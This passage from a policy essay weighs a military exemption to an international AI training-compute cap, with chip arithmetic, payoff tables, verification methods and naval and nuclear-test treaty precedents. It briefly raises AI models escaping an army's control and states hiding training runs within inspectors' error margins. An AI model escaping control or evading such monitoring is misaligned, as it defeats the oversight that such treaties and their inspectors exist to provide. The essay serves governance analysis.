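If a treaty exempts armed forces outright, an army can train above the cap openly, without relying on lenient inspectors. It can use as many chips as its government will pay for, while companies in the same country keep to the limit. The damage depends partly on the size of the exempt sites and partly on how companies and rival governments respond.

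### The size of an exempt site

At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The table shows how many H100-equivalents an army would need to complete runs of different sizes in that time. It assumes that each uses 1 kW of power and that 16 cost about $500,000, the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues.

| Size of run | H100-equivalents | Power | Price of the chips |
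|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 300 | 0.3 MW | $9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,000 | 3 MW | $90 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 | 30 MW | $900 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 300,000 | 300 MW | $9 billion |

About 300 H100-equivalents, which would fit in three shipping containers, could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days. In the same time, an army with 30,000 could train a model with 100 times as much computation as the cap allows, and then start another. Those 30,000 are about 0.15% of the leading AI computing capacity that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. An exemption could therefore cover a negligible share of registered chips and still put one organisation far ahead of everyone who obeyed the cap. Better methods might let companies training at the cap match the army's first model within a few years, but by then the army would have newer ones.

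### The case for exempting armies

Governments may refuse a treaty that binds their armed forces. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, yet most states have given up chemical weapons instead, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to the states that have them. Nobody knows how useful large general models will be in war. A government that expects them to be decisive will see a cap on its army's compute as a demand to give up the next important weapon, and may prefer no treaty.

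Inspections are a problem even for a government that would accept the limit. Lamberth and Scharre cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on how the transparency needed to show that a state is complying may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. The training data for a model that detects submarines, for example, could show a foreign inspector which submarines the navy can hear.

Supporters of an exemption can also point out that much military AI is narrow, and a model that only recognises ships on radar is unlikely to escape anyone's control. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, and an army could train a small model without an exemption because it would be below the cap. The army might still want relief from the monitoring that applies to smaller runs. An exemption from the cap itself matters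 only for large runs, and most of those produce general models. The exceptions, such as a narrow model trained on a huge amount of drone video, could go through a procedure like the one in paragraph 4 of the MIRI draft's Article IV.

The argument I find hardest to dismiss would be about numbers, and it needs no sympathy for armies.

A cap on companies alone would still end most of the training now done above the threshold because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, AI comes predominantly from the civilian sector. Companies could no longer race to release larger models, and nobody could publish the weights of a new one for criminals to download. The few remaining military projects would have fewer users and face less commercial pressure.

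### What changes when an army owns the model

A model that could escape an international laboratory's control could also escape an army's, but the two institutions differ in important ways.

Some of the differences favour the army. It has experience guarding secrets, can keep a model off the internet, and has no reason to sell access to the public. This should reduce theft and criminal misuse.

Other hazards probably get worse. An army is more likely than a company to connect a model to weapons, and outside researchers can't report faults in a model whose existence is secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that if a country's military came to consist largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country. A general planning a coup would then need far fewer soldiers to cooperate.

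A model trained under the exemption may also leave the laboratory. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model of about 900 billion parameters, which is small enough to fit on a portable drive. An army could also let a contractor train smaller models on the exempt model's output. The contractor would then have a new teacher model that developers could not otherwise train under the cap, and its own training run could be lawful.

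### Moving civilian work under the exemption

A company that wants to keep training large models could do so for the military. It might lease part of its data centre to the defence ministry, get security clearances for its engineers and sign a contract for a "defence" model. The chips could stay where they are, and the same people could do much the same work. The Soviet Union tried something similar with conventional forces when it reassigned army units to its navy.

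The US Defense Department already has commercial ties to AI developers, having awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in mid-2025. At the 2025 price, $200 million would buy about 6,400 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or 22 times the MIRI cap.

These contracts also suggest that an exemption might protect little existing military training and could give governments a reason to start more. An army that buys models from companies does not have to train its own. Once a cap stopped those companies from training larger models, the army could get a better one only by paying for an exempt run.

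Defining the exemption by purpose would not prevent relabelling, because a general model's purpose is hard to detect. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a device attached to an AI chip to check how it is used could even tell whether the chip was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Defining the exemption by operator would be easier to check, but a ministry could satisfy that test by taking over the lease.

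An exemption would also encourage governments to put AI chips where they are hardest to inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises states to keep AI facilities away from advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can later visit the chips without seeing the weapons. Under an exemption, a government that followed this advice would give up the chance to train above the cap.

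However, if the treaty also restricted the use of models above the cap, a company that relabelled a training run as military could not sell the resulting model to the public, and few firms would train one without a buyer. Defence budgets would pay for some of the lost commercial work but probably not all of it. The exemption's effect therefore depends on how much commercial training moves to military projects.

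### Why each side would expect the other to use it

Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. An exemption would make this suspicion worse, because a government that did not use it would have no agreed way to prove that it had not.

Suppose countries A and B have accepted a cap with a military exemption. Each can start a military programme above the cap or hold back. Both countries lose 1 point for every programme, because of the accidents, thefts and crises it might cause. If only one country has a programme, it also gains 3 points of military advantage, and its rival loses a further 3. The numbers are invented. In each cell, A's result comes first.

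| | B holds back | B uses the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A uses the exemption** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by using the exemption and 0 by holding back. If B uses it, A gets −2 by using it too and −4 by holding back. A therefore does better by using the exemption whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both use the exemption and get −2 each, although they would get 0 each if both held back.

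The advantage could be larger than 3. Aarne and Petrie warn that a lead in AI may help a country develop even better AI, so that its rivals can't catch up. They suggest that equal caps on training compute might weaken this effect enough to stabilise relations between major powers. A military exemption would remove the cap from the projects that rivals fear most.

The result changes if the danger outweighs the advantage. If each programme lowered both countries' scores by 4 points, A would get −1 if it were the only one to train, and each country would do better by holding back, whatever the other did. But governments that believed this would have little reason to ask for an exemption.

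It also changes if each side can discover the other's programme early. Suppose B finds out and starts its own programme when A has gained only half its advantage. A ends up with 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, worse than the 0 it would get if both held back. B ends up with −3.5, better than the −4 it would get by doing nothing, so A should expect B to respond. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about military systems, arguing that verification could be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other stops cooperating.

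The historical evidence on partial rules is mixed. Lamberth and Scharre find that states have generally complied better in wartime with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Britain and Germany at first bombed only military targets in the Second World War, but they abandoned this restraint after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. But the United States and the Soviet Union complied with several missile treaties that had complicated rules. Those treaties limited what the two countries could build in peacetime, which is closer to what a compute cap would do.

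### When an exempt cap is better than none

To compare a cap that exempts the military with no cap, the model has to include companies. Suppose that without a cap, each country has three companies training above the threshold, and its army buys from them. Each company's programme lowers both countries' scores by 1 point, and the military advantages cancel out, so the six programmes leave each country at −6. With the cap and its exemption, each country loses 1 point through inspections and forgone commercial benefits. The result then depends on how many programmes continue as military ones.

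| Under a cap with an exemption | Each country's result | Compared with −6 for no cap |
|---|---|---|
| One military programme in each country | −2 − 1 = −3 | Better |
| Two in each country | −4 − 1 = −5 | Slightly better |
| Three in each country | −6 − 1 = −7 | Worse |
| One in each, with secrecy doubling the danger | −4 − 1 = −5 | Slightly better |
| Two in each, with secrecy doubling the danger | −8 − 1 = −9 | Worse |

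A compute cap with a military exemption is better than no cap as long as most commercial programmes end and secrecy does not make the remaining ones much more dangerous. If companies can move all their work into military programmes, the parties take on the burdens of a treaty without any benefit.

A full cap would be better still. If both sides obeyed it and it cost no more to run, each would be at −1. But demanding a full cap might mean getting none. If p is the chance that the demand succeeds, and failure leaves the countries at −6, then refusing to offer an exemption is better than the first case in the table only if

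−p − 6(1 − p) > −3, or p > 0.6

If two programmes survived in each country, p would only have to exceed 0.2. A negotiator who expects a lot of relabelling should therefore be much more willing to risk ending up with no agreement.

Adding up points is misleading if a single programme could cause an irreversible catastrophe. If each programme has an independent 10% chance of doing so, cutting the number of programmes from six to two reduces the overall risk from 47% to 19%. At 50% each, the same cut reduces it only from 98% to 75%. Scher and colleagues would probably consider 50% closer to the truth for superintelligence, which helps explain why their draft has no military exemption. People who worry mainly about misuse or commercial haste have more reason to accept one.

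### Checking a secret site without learning its secrets

Secrecy would be a weaker argument for a military exemption if inspectors could confirm, without seeing a site's work, that the site had obeyed the cap. Harack and colleagues assume that armies will use AI for secret purposes and that future treaties may have to cover those uses. They conclude that states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even then.

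In the basic method, inspectors count the chips at a site and work out how much computation those chips could perform. The army declares, in a protected form, what it used the chips for. Inspectors then check that the computation left unexplained is too small for a prohibited run.

This is much harder at large sites. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100-equivalents can perform 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have to account for about 71% of that computation to rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP. At a site with 30,000 H100-equivalents, they would have to account for about 99%. A 5% error at the larger site could hide a run five times the size of the MIRI cap, but would hardly matter under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects measurements taken from outside the chips to have significant margins of error, so they are better suited to a high cap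 or a small site.

Power use is one such measurement. Sensors record how much electricity the chips draw, and analysts compare this with what the declared work should need. An undeclared run might show up as extra power use, or as declared work that took suspiciously long. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to identify the type of work this way if a well-funded state were trying to deceive them, though temporary access to the code would help.

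Network recording gives more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system in which inspectors record a timestamped hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that identifies data without revealing them. If the inspectors later ask about a particular period, the army must show that its declared work matches the recorded hashes. The method is meant to expose undeclared work, and inspectors need other tests to decide whether the declared work was lawful.

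Inspectors could check that the declared work is genuine by rerunning random samples of it. The army would send the code and data for a few segments of a training run to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the material matched the earlier hashes, repeat the calculation and compare the results. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building. The inspectors could keep their tests secret in the same way, so the army could not prepare for them.

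Existing chips offer a limited version of this protection, called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing each other the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated it on AI evaluations. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers it probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. That caution seems justified, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology.

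Another approach is to make large training runs impractical, so that inspectors need to know less about the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text going into and out of a finished model, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. An army could then use its models in secret. A group of 128 H100-equivalents would need about 228 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but it would exceed the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 23 days.

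All these methods require somebody to check the equipment. Under managed access, the army might cover screens and labels, escort inspectors along an agreed route, and let them count racks, examine seals and read meters. Nuclear inspectors have worked under escort for decades. However, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the task of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as ensuring that nobody diverts nuclear technology for military purposes. Its experience may therefore transfer more easily to civilian data centres than to secret military ones.

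The location of a site can itself be secret. Harack and colleagues propose research on containerised data centres that an army could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. Inspectors could presumably examine and seal each container before it left.

The army would also worry that a foreign sensor might spy on it. Both sides could agree on a simple design, watch the factory and take random samples apart. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one chip-security device in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. But a spy agency may need only one compromised sensor, and sampling would probably miss it. Physical limits on what the sensors can transmit therefore matter more.

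| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | The most computation a site could perform | Available now, if inspectors may enter |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a hidden run | Available now, but weaker with vetted and closely watched staff |
| Confidential computing | That an agreed program ran on the declared data | On some current chips, but doubtful for state secrets |
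| Limits on connections between chips | That chips can't easily join in a large run | Likely to need only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Power sensors | Signs of undeclared work | Needs suitable sensors and better predictions of power use |
| Network recording | That declared work matches the traffic | Needs new devices, and redesigned hardware for full coverage |
| Rerunning samples | That declared work is genuine | Needs trusted computers and tests for faked records |
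| Neutral data centre | That secret material passes an agreed test | Needs a secure design and a site both sides accept |

Estimates of the development time vary. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chips might be ready after several months of focused effort, while new features inside chips would take several years to design and spread. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that states could probably evade the technical methods until that research makes substantial progress.

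If these estimates are roughly right, secrecy is a reason to exempt military sites for a few years, but a much weaker reason to exempt them permanently. A permanent exemption would also delay the research, because armies that expected no inspections would have little reason to help make them safe.

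## Treaties with size limits: warships and nuclear tests

Negotiators of earlier arms treaties also left out activities that governments refused to limit or could not verify. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each navy's total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers. The test ban of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the air but not underground. Governments made heavy use of both gaps. Later treaties narrowed the gap for cruisers in 1930 and for underground tests in 1974.

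### A total for battleships, a size limit for cruisers

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty to stop an expensive race in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in the series Foreign Relations of the United States, counted a new warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8-inch calibre. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships once they had replaced their existing fleets, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Aircraft carriers had separate totals.

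The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of smaller warships. Article XI limited each one to 10,000 tons, and Article XII limited the guns on new ships to 8 inches, but a navy could build as many as its government would pay for. Ten cruisers of 10,000 tons would add 100,000 tons to a fleet. That was nearly a third of Japan's allowance for capital ships, and cruisers did not count toward that allowance.

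The American delegates had wanted to extend the capital-ship ratios to other types of ship. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, reports that Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted, and that the dispute became so heated that the negotiators dropped any total for smaller ships. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, puts more weight on French resistance. It traces the figure of 70 to Admiral John Jellicoe, who toured the empire in 1919 and 1920. Without a limit on the total, Britain and the other powers remained free to build cruisers.

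The negotiators based the size limit on Britain's Hawkins class, according to Naval Gazing. These were large cruisers with 7.5-inch guns, so a limit of 8 inches allowed slightly more powerful guns than theirs.

The treaty also needed a rule for counting weight, and it used *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. A navy that had to cross the Pacific could therefore build ships with large fuel tanks without counting the fuel against its limit.

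### Treaty cruisers and the Geneva conference

The size limit soon became the standard size for a new cruiser. By 1930 the United States was planning to complete fifteen 8-inch-gun cruisers by 1935, totaling 150,000 tons, or an average of 10,000 tons each. Other navies also built close to the limit. The next treaty's ceilings for this type averaged about 9,800 tons a ship for Britain and 9,000 for Japan, and both figures include some smaller ships.

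Britain had kept the right to build 70 cruisers but, Weapons and Warfare notes, could not afford that many of the new size. A cheaper ship with 6-inch guns would have suited protecting trade, but would have been at a disadvantage against a rival's 8-inch cruiser. Britain therefore tried to lower the size limit at Geneva in 1927 and at London in 1930.

At Geneva, Britain, the United States and Japan tried to agree on totals for cruisers and other smaller ships. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, most of them small. The United States had fewer overseas bases and wanted larger ships with a longer range, and it would not accept a total high enough for Britain's plan. The conference ended without an agreement, and the cruiser total remained unsettled for another three years.

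### The London limits

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally limited the total tonnage of smaller types of warship. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the tonnage each of three navies could have at the end of 1936.

| Type | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
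| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Splitting cruisers by gun size settled the dispute that had made the Geneva conference fail. The United States was allowed more heavy cruisers, which had the larger guns, and Britain more light ones. The treaty also let the United States exchange any of its last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light ones. Japan was allowed about 70% of the American total across all these types, compared with 60% for capital ships.

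The London treaty also corrected an oversight in the Washington treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier. The earlier definition included only ships displacing more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward the limit on total carrier tonnage. The London definition covered any surface warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement".

The treaty still allowed some flexibility. The new totals did not bind France or Italy, and a party that felt threatened by an outsider's shipbuilding could raise its own limits. The other two parties could then raise theirs in proportion. A light cruiser could still displace up to 10,000 tons. Japan built its large Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns so that the ships counted as light cruisers, then replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after the treaty expired.

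### The exemption for ships of 600 tons

Article 8 of the London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less from every limit, whatever weapons they carried. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were also exempt if they had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, and a designed speed of no more than 20 knots. Submarines of any size counted toward the limits. Parties did not have to notify one another of new exempt ships, but they had to report the size and main gun of every other new ship.

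Japan had a smaller destroyer allowance than Britain or the United States, and used the exemption to supplement that allowance. It designed the Chidori-class torpedo boats to stay below 600 tons while carrying the guns and torpedoes of a larger ship. The boats were top-heavy, and one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934. The navy had to rebuild the class with fewer weapons and more ballast.

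Japan completed only four of these boats. Even at the full 600 tons each, they would have added 2,400 tons to a destroyer allowance of 105,500, or about 2%. The exemption did little harm because such a small hull could carry only so much, as Japan discovered when it overloaded the boats.

### What the cruiser gap caused

The Washington and London treaties both expired on 31 December 1936. The Washington Treaty would have continued by default, but any party could end it with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934 because it would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the opening of the 1936 successor treaty, which lists the United States, France and the British Empire as parties but not Japan or Italy. Japan left over the fleet totals, so the cruiser gap, which the parties had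 mostly closed by then, did not end the system.

The gap's effect on the number of cruisers built is harder to estimate. Britain wanted 70 cruisers before the treaty existed, and without a treaty the navies would presumably have built both cruisers and battleships. The treaty did free some money that could have gone into cruisers, though governments had other uses for it. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that the United States scrapped fifteen capital ships that it had launched or was still building, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

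There is better evidence that the limit affected the size of cruisers. The United States planned its heavy cruisers around the 10,000-ton maximum, and Britain built large cruisers while campaigning for smaller ones. A navy that chose a smaller design couldn't be sure that its rivals would do the same. The limit probably made cruisers bigger and more heavily armed than Britain, at least, would have chosen. Because bigger ships cost more, the limit may also have reduced the number that Britain built.

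The 1922 treaty clearly left room for more cruisers than a low cap on total cruiser tonnage would have. By 1930 the three navies had built or planned so many heavy cruisers that the London negotiators allowed them a combined 435,200 tons. But Britain would not have signed a low cap in 1922, so the practical alternative was probably a cap high enough to permit much of the same building.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

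Nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive dust, or fallout, around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 of them between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). An American government study later tentatively estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Public alarm pushed the three governments to negotiate a ban on all tests, and at the end of 1958 they stopped testing while they talked.

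Aircraft and ground stations could detect an atmospheric test by sampling the air. An underground test had to be detected from its vibrations, which could resemble those of an earthquake. In 1958 a conference of Western and Soviet experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests as small as five kilotons. New American data then suggested that the experts had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that this conclusion was mistaken, but it hardened the American demand for inspections at the time.

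In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which the parties would have suspended for a limited period. They still had to agree on how long the suspension would last and how many inspections each country would accept. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the talks lost momentum.

By early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were perhaps three inspections a year apart in their talks on a nuclear test ban. The United States had at first wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again at the end of 1962. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the American demand had fallen to seven by February 1963, and Burr and Montford find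 that President John F. Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

The Americans and Soviets were much further apart on the purpose of inspections. American officials had seen them partly as a way to open up Soviet society, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev regarded them as spying. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". At a meeting in Moscow on 15 July 1963, he refused to accept even one inspection.

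Leaving underground tests out of the treaty avoided the problem, because each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water from outside the other's territory. The negotiators finished the text within ten days. It banned explosions in those three environments. Underground explosions remained legal as long as their radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The parties also promised to seek an end to all tests, but set no date.

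Kennedy also had to satisfy his own generals, who could have persuaded the Senate to reject the treaty. He won their support by promising more money for the weapons laboratories and an aggressive programme of underground tests, which the treaty exempted (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

### Testing after 1963

The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere and continued underground. The table combines the totals in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* with the United Nations' rounded figures for atmospheric tests. The last column gives the difference, which consists almost entirely of underground tests.

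| Country | All tests | In the atmosphere | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | Over 200 | About 800 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | Over 200 | About 500 |
| Britain | 45 | About 20 | About 25 |
| France | 210 | About 50 | About 160 |
| China | 45 | Over 20 | About 20 |

The three signatories conducted all of their atmospheric tests before the treaty and most of their underground tests after it. In total, they conducted about three times as many tests underground as in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign, and continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

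These totals don't show that the gap caused 1,300 tests. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, when no treaty restricted them, and the world total for 1962, 178, is still the record for a single year. Without the treaty, they would probably have kept testing at a high rate, often in the open air. The treaty mainly changed where they tested, which greatly reduced people's exposure to fallout around the world.

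The gap did more damage to the chances of a complete ban. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty removed the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, and with it much of the public pressure for a wider ban. Burr and Montford add that the treaty made underground testing routine. Negotiators could not get a complete ban in July 1963, but the partial ban may have made one harder to get later.

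### The 150-kiloton limit

The next step was a limit on the size of underground tests. In 1974 American and Soviet officials drafted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty with a blank space for the number, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev were to settle at their summit. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76*, describes this arrangement. They chose 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. (The yield is the energy that an explosion releases.)

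The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, 21 months after the signing, which gave both countries time to finish larger tests. Both had exceeded 150 kilotons many times in the previous decade. From 1976 they could no longer test new warheads at yields above 150 kilotons, but the treaty set no fixed limit on the number of smaller tests and required only that they keep it "to a minimum".

Checking the limit meant estimating a yield from vibrations recorded thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists use a relationship of this form, in which m is the magnitude of the vibrations and Y is the yield in kilotons:

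m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

The value of b is roughly 0.75 for large explosions. The value of a depends on the ground, because hard or waterlogged rock transmits the shock better than dry, porous rock. An error of only 0.1 in m or a changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.1 ÷ 0.75), or about 1.36. A 150-kiloton explosion could therefore be estimated at 110 or 204 kilotons.

The treaty's protocol therefore required each country to describe the geology of its test sites and to give the true yields of two past or future tests in each distinct area. The other side could then use the known yield and measured magnitude of a test to work out the value of *a* for that area. But the parties were to exchange this information only when they ratified the treaty.

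The countries could not predict their own yields exactly either. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* quotes in full their understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. They never defined "slight". In the 1976 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brent Scowcroft, President Gerald Ford's national security adviser, instructed the American negotiator not to commit the United States to any figure.

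The same memorandum confirmed that the United States would test weapons designed for yields of up to 150 kilotons, which left no margin below the limit. If actual yields fall evenly on either side of the design yield, about half of all tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed the limit, so three such tests a year would be enough to use up the allowance. Although Scowcroft also asked for measures to make breaches less likely, weapons designers could now make use of a tolerance meant for accidents.

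Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, though in 1976 each announced that it would respect the limit in the meantime. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a report from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, was among the American criticisms that accused the Soviet Union of breaking it. With errors as large as those in the example above, a reading somewhat over 150 kilotons was weak evidence of cheating, and the two countries would not exchange the information that would have reduced the errors until they ratified the treaty.

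The two governments began to negotiate stronger checks in November 1987 and finished in June 1990. Under the new terms, each side could measure the shock wave in the ground near any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, which is much more direct than a distant reading. Each side could also inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

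### Peaceful explosions, single and grouped

Article III of the 1974 treaty left an obvious gap by excluding underground explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals or helping to extract gas. The Soviet Union had an active programme of such explosions, while the United States had found no use for them that was both practical and affordable. NTI's *Global Nuclear Testing 1945-2006* counts 116 Soviet and 27 American peaceful explosions in all.

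A nuclear device that can dig a canal can also serve as a bomb, as India's self-described peaceful explosion of May 1974 had just shown. Without a further agreement, either country could have tested a 500-kiloton weapon and described the test as a peaceful explosion. Article III therefore required the parties to negotiate a separate treaty "at the earliest possible time". The American government backed this commitment, unlike the promise of 1963, by not sending the 1974 treaty to the Senate until the second treaty was ready. The two countries signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty on 28 May 1976. It applied to all such explosions after 31 March, when the weapons limit began.

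The treaties classified nuclear explosions by location so that no one had to judge a device's purpose. Any explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere came under the treaty on peaceful explosions, which had the same 150-kiloton limit. A State Department briefing, *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, explains that the negotiators looked hard for a way to allow larger peaceful explosions without helping weapons designers, and found none. A statement accompanying the treaty on peaceful explosions specified that testing a new explosive device was not a peaceful use, so developers could not move that work away from the test sites.

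Large engineering projects might need several explosions in quick succession. Distant instruments would record only their combined effect, so a country could hide one large explosion among small ones. For example, it could declare a row of four 100-kiloton explosions but set off one of 310 kilotons and three of 30, since the total yield is 400 kilotons in both cases.

The treaty dealt with this by defining a *group explosion* as two or more explosions, each no more than five seconds after the last, whose positions could all be connected by straight lines of no more than 40 kilometres. A group could total no more than 1,500 kilotons, and each explosion in it still had to stay within 150 kilotons. The checks, set out in the same briefing, became stricter as the total rose.

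| Planned total yield | What the other country could do |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | Check from a distance, using information supplied in advance |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Send observers, if both countries agreed they were needed |
| 150 to 500 kilotons | Send observers and measure each explosion separately |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons | Also install seismometers nearby to detect an undeclared extra explosion |

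The observers could lower a measuring cable into each hole that contained an explosive. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976) points out that the Soviet Union had never before accepted on-site observation on its territory under an arms control agreement. It had refused even one inspection in 1963, but then the inspectors could have asked to visit any place where the ground had shaken. Now observers would come only to sites that the Soviet Union had chosen for large explosions.

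The 1990 protocol was even stricter. Under the text in the State Department's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, a group of explosions could not exceed 150 kilotons in total unless the parties first agreed on specific procedures for measuring each one. Both treaties entered into force on the same day, and neither country could leave the peaceful explosions treaty while the weapons treaty remained in force.

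This gap closed more neatly than the others, but the circumstances were favourable. Only two countries had to agree, one of them had no plans for peaceful explosions, and the other, the Soviet Union, could continue its programme below the limit.

### The comprehensive ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, regardless of size or place. It removes the underground exemption and the 150-kiloton threshold found in earlier treaties. By late 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it.

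The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by all 44 listed countries with nuclear technology, and nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. Only these last three are known to have carried out tests since 1996, ten in all by the Arms Control Association's count. The norm against testing has held quite well even without a treaty in force, but the promise that the parties made in 1963 remains legally unfulfilled after 63 years.

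### Size floors for training runs

Ships and bombs differ from AI models, but these cases suggest that parties setting a size floor for training runs should assume developers will work right up to it, as navies did with the 10,000-ton cruiser and weapons designers did with 150 kilotons. If runs become dangerous at 10^22 FLOP, the floor therefore has to be lower, with a margin for measurement error. The parties also need a rule for adding related runs together, like the one for group explosions, and it would help to agree on it before the cap takes effect. The 600-ton exemption is the most encouraging precedent, because the floor was so low that Japan gained almost nothing from it. But a 600-ton hull could carry little more in 1936 than in 1930, whereas Scher and colleagues expect models trained with a fixed amount of computation to keep improving. A floor that is harmless when the parties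 sign may not be harmless ten years later, so they would need a way to lower it faster than the 150-kiloton limit came into force, which took 16 years from signing.

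## Treaties that left weapon types for later: missiles and conventional forces

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to limit their long-range nuclear missiles. Their agreement, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers (silos on land and launch tubes on submarines) but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both countries then added thousands of warheads, and no treaty limiting the warheads themselves entered into force until 1994.

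### What SALT I left out

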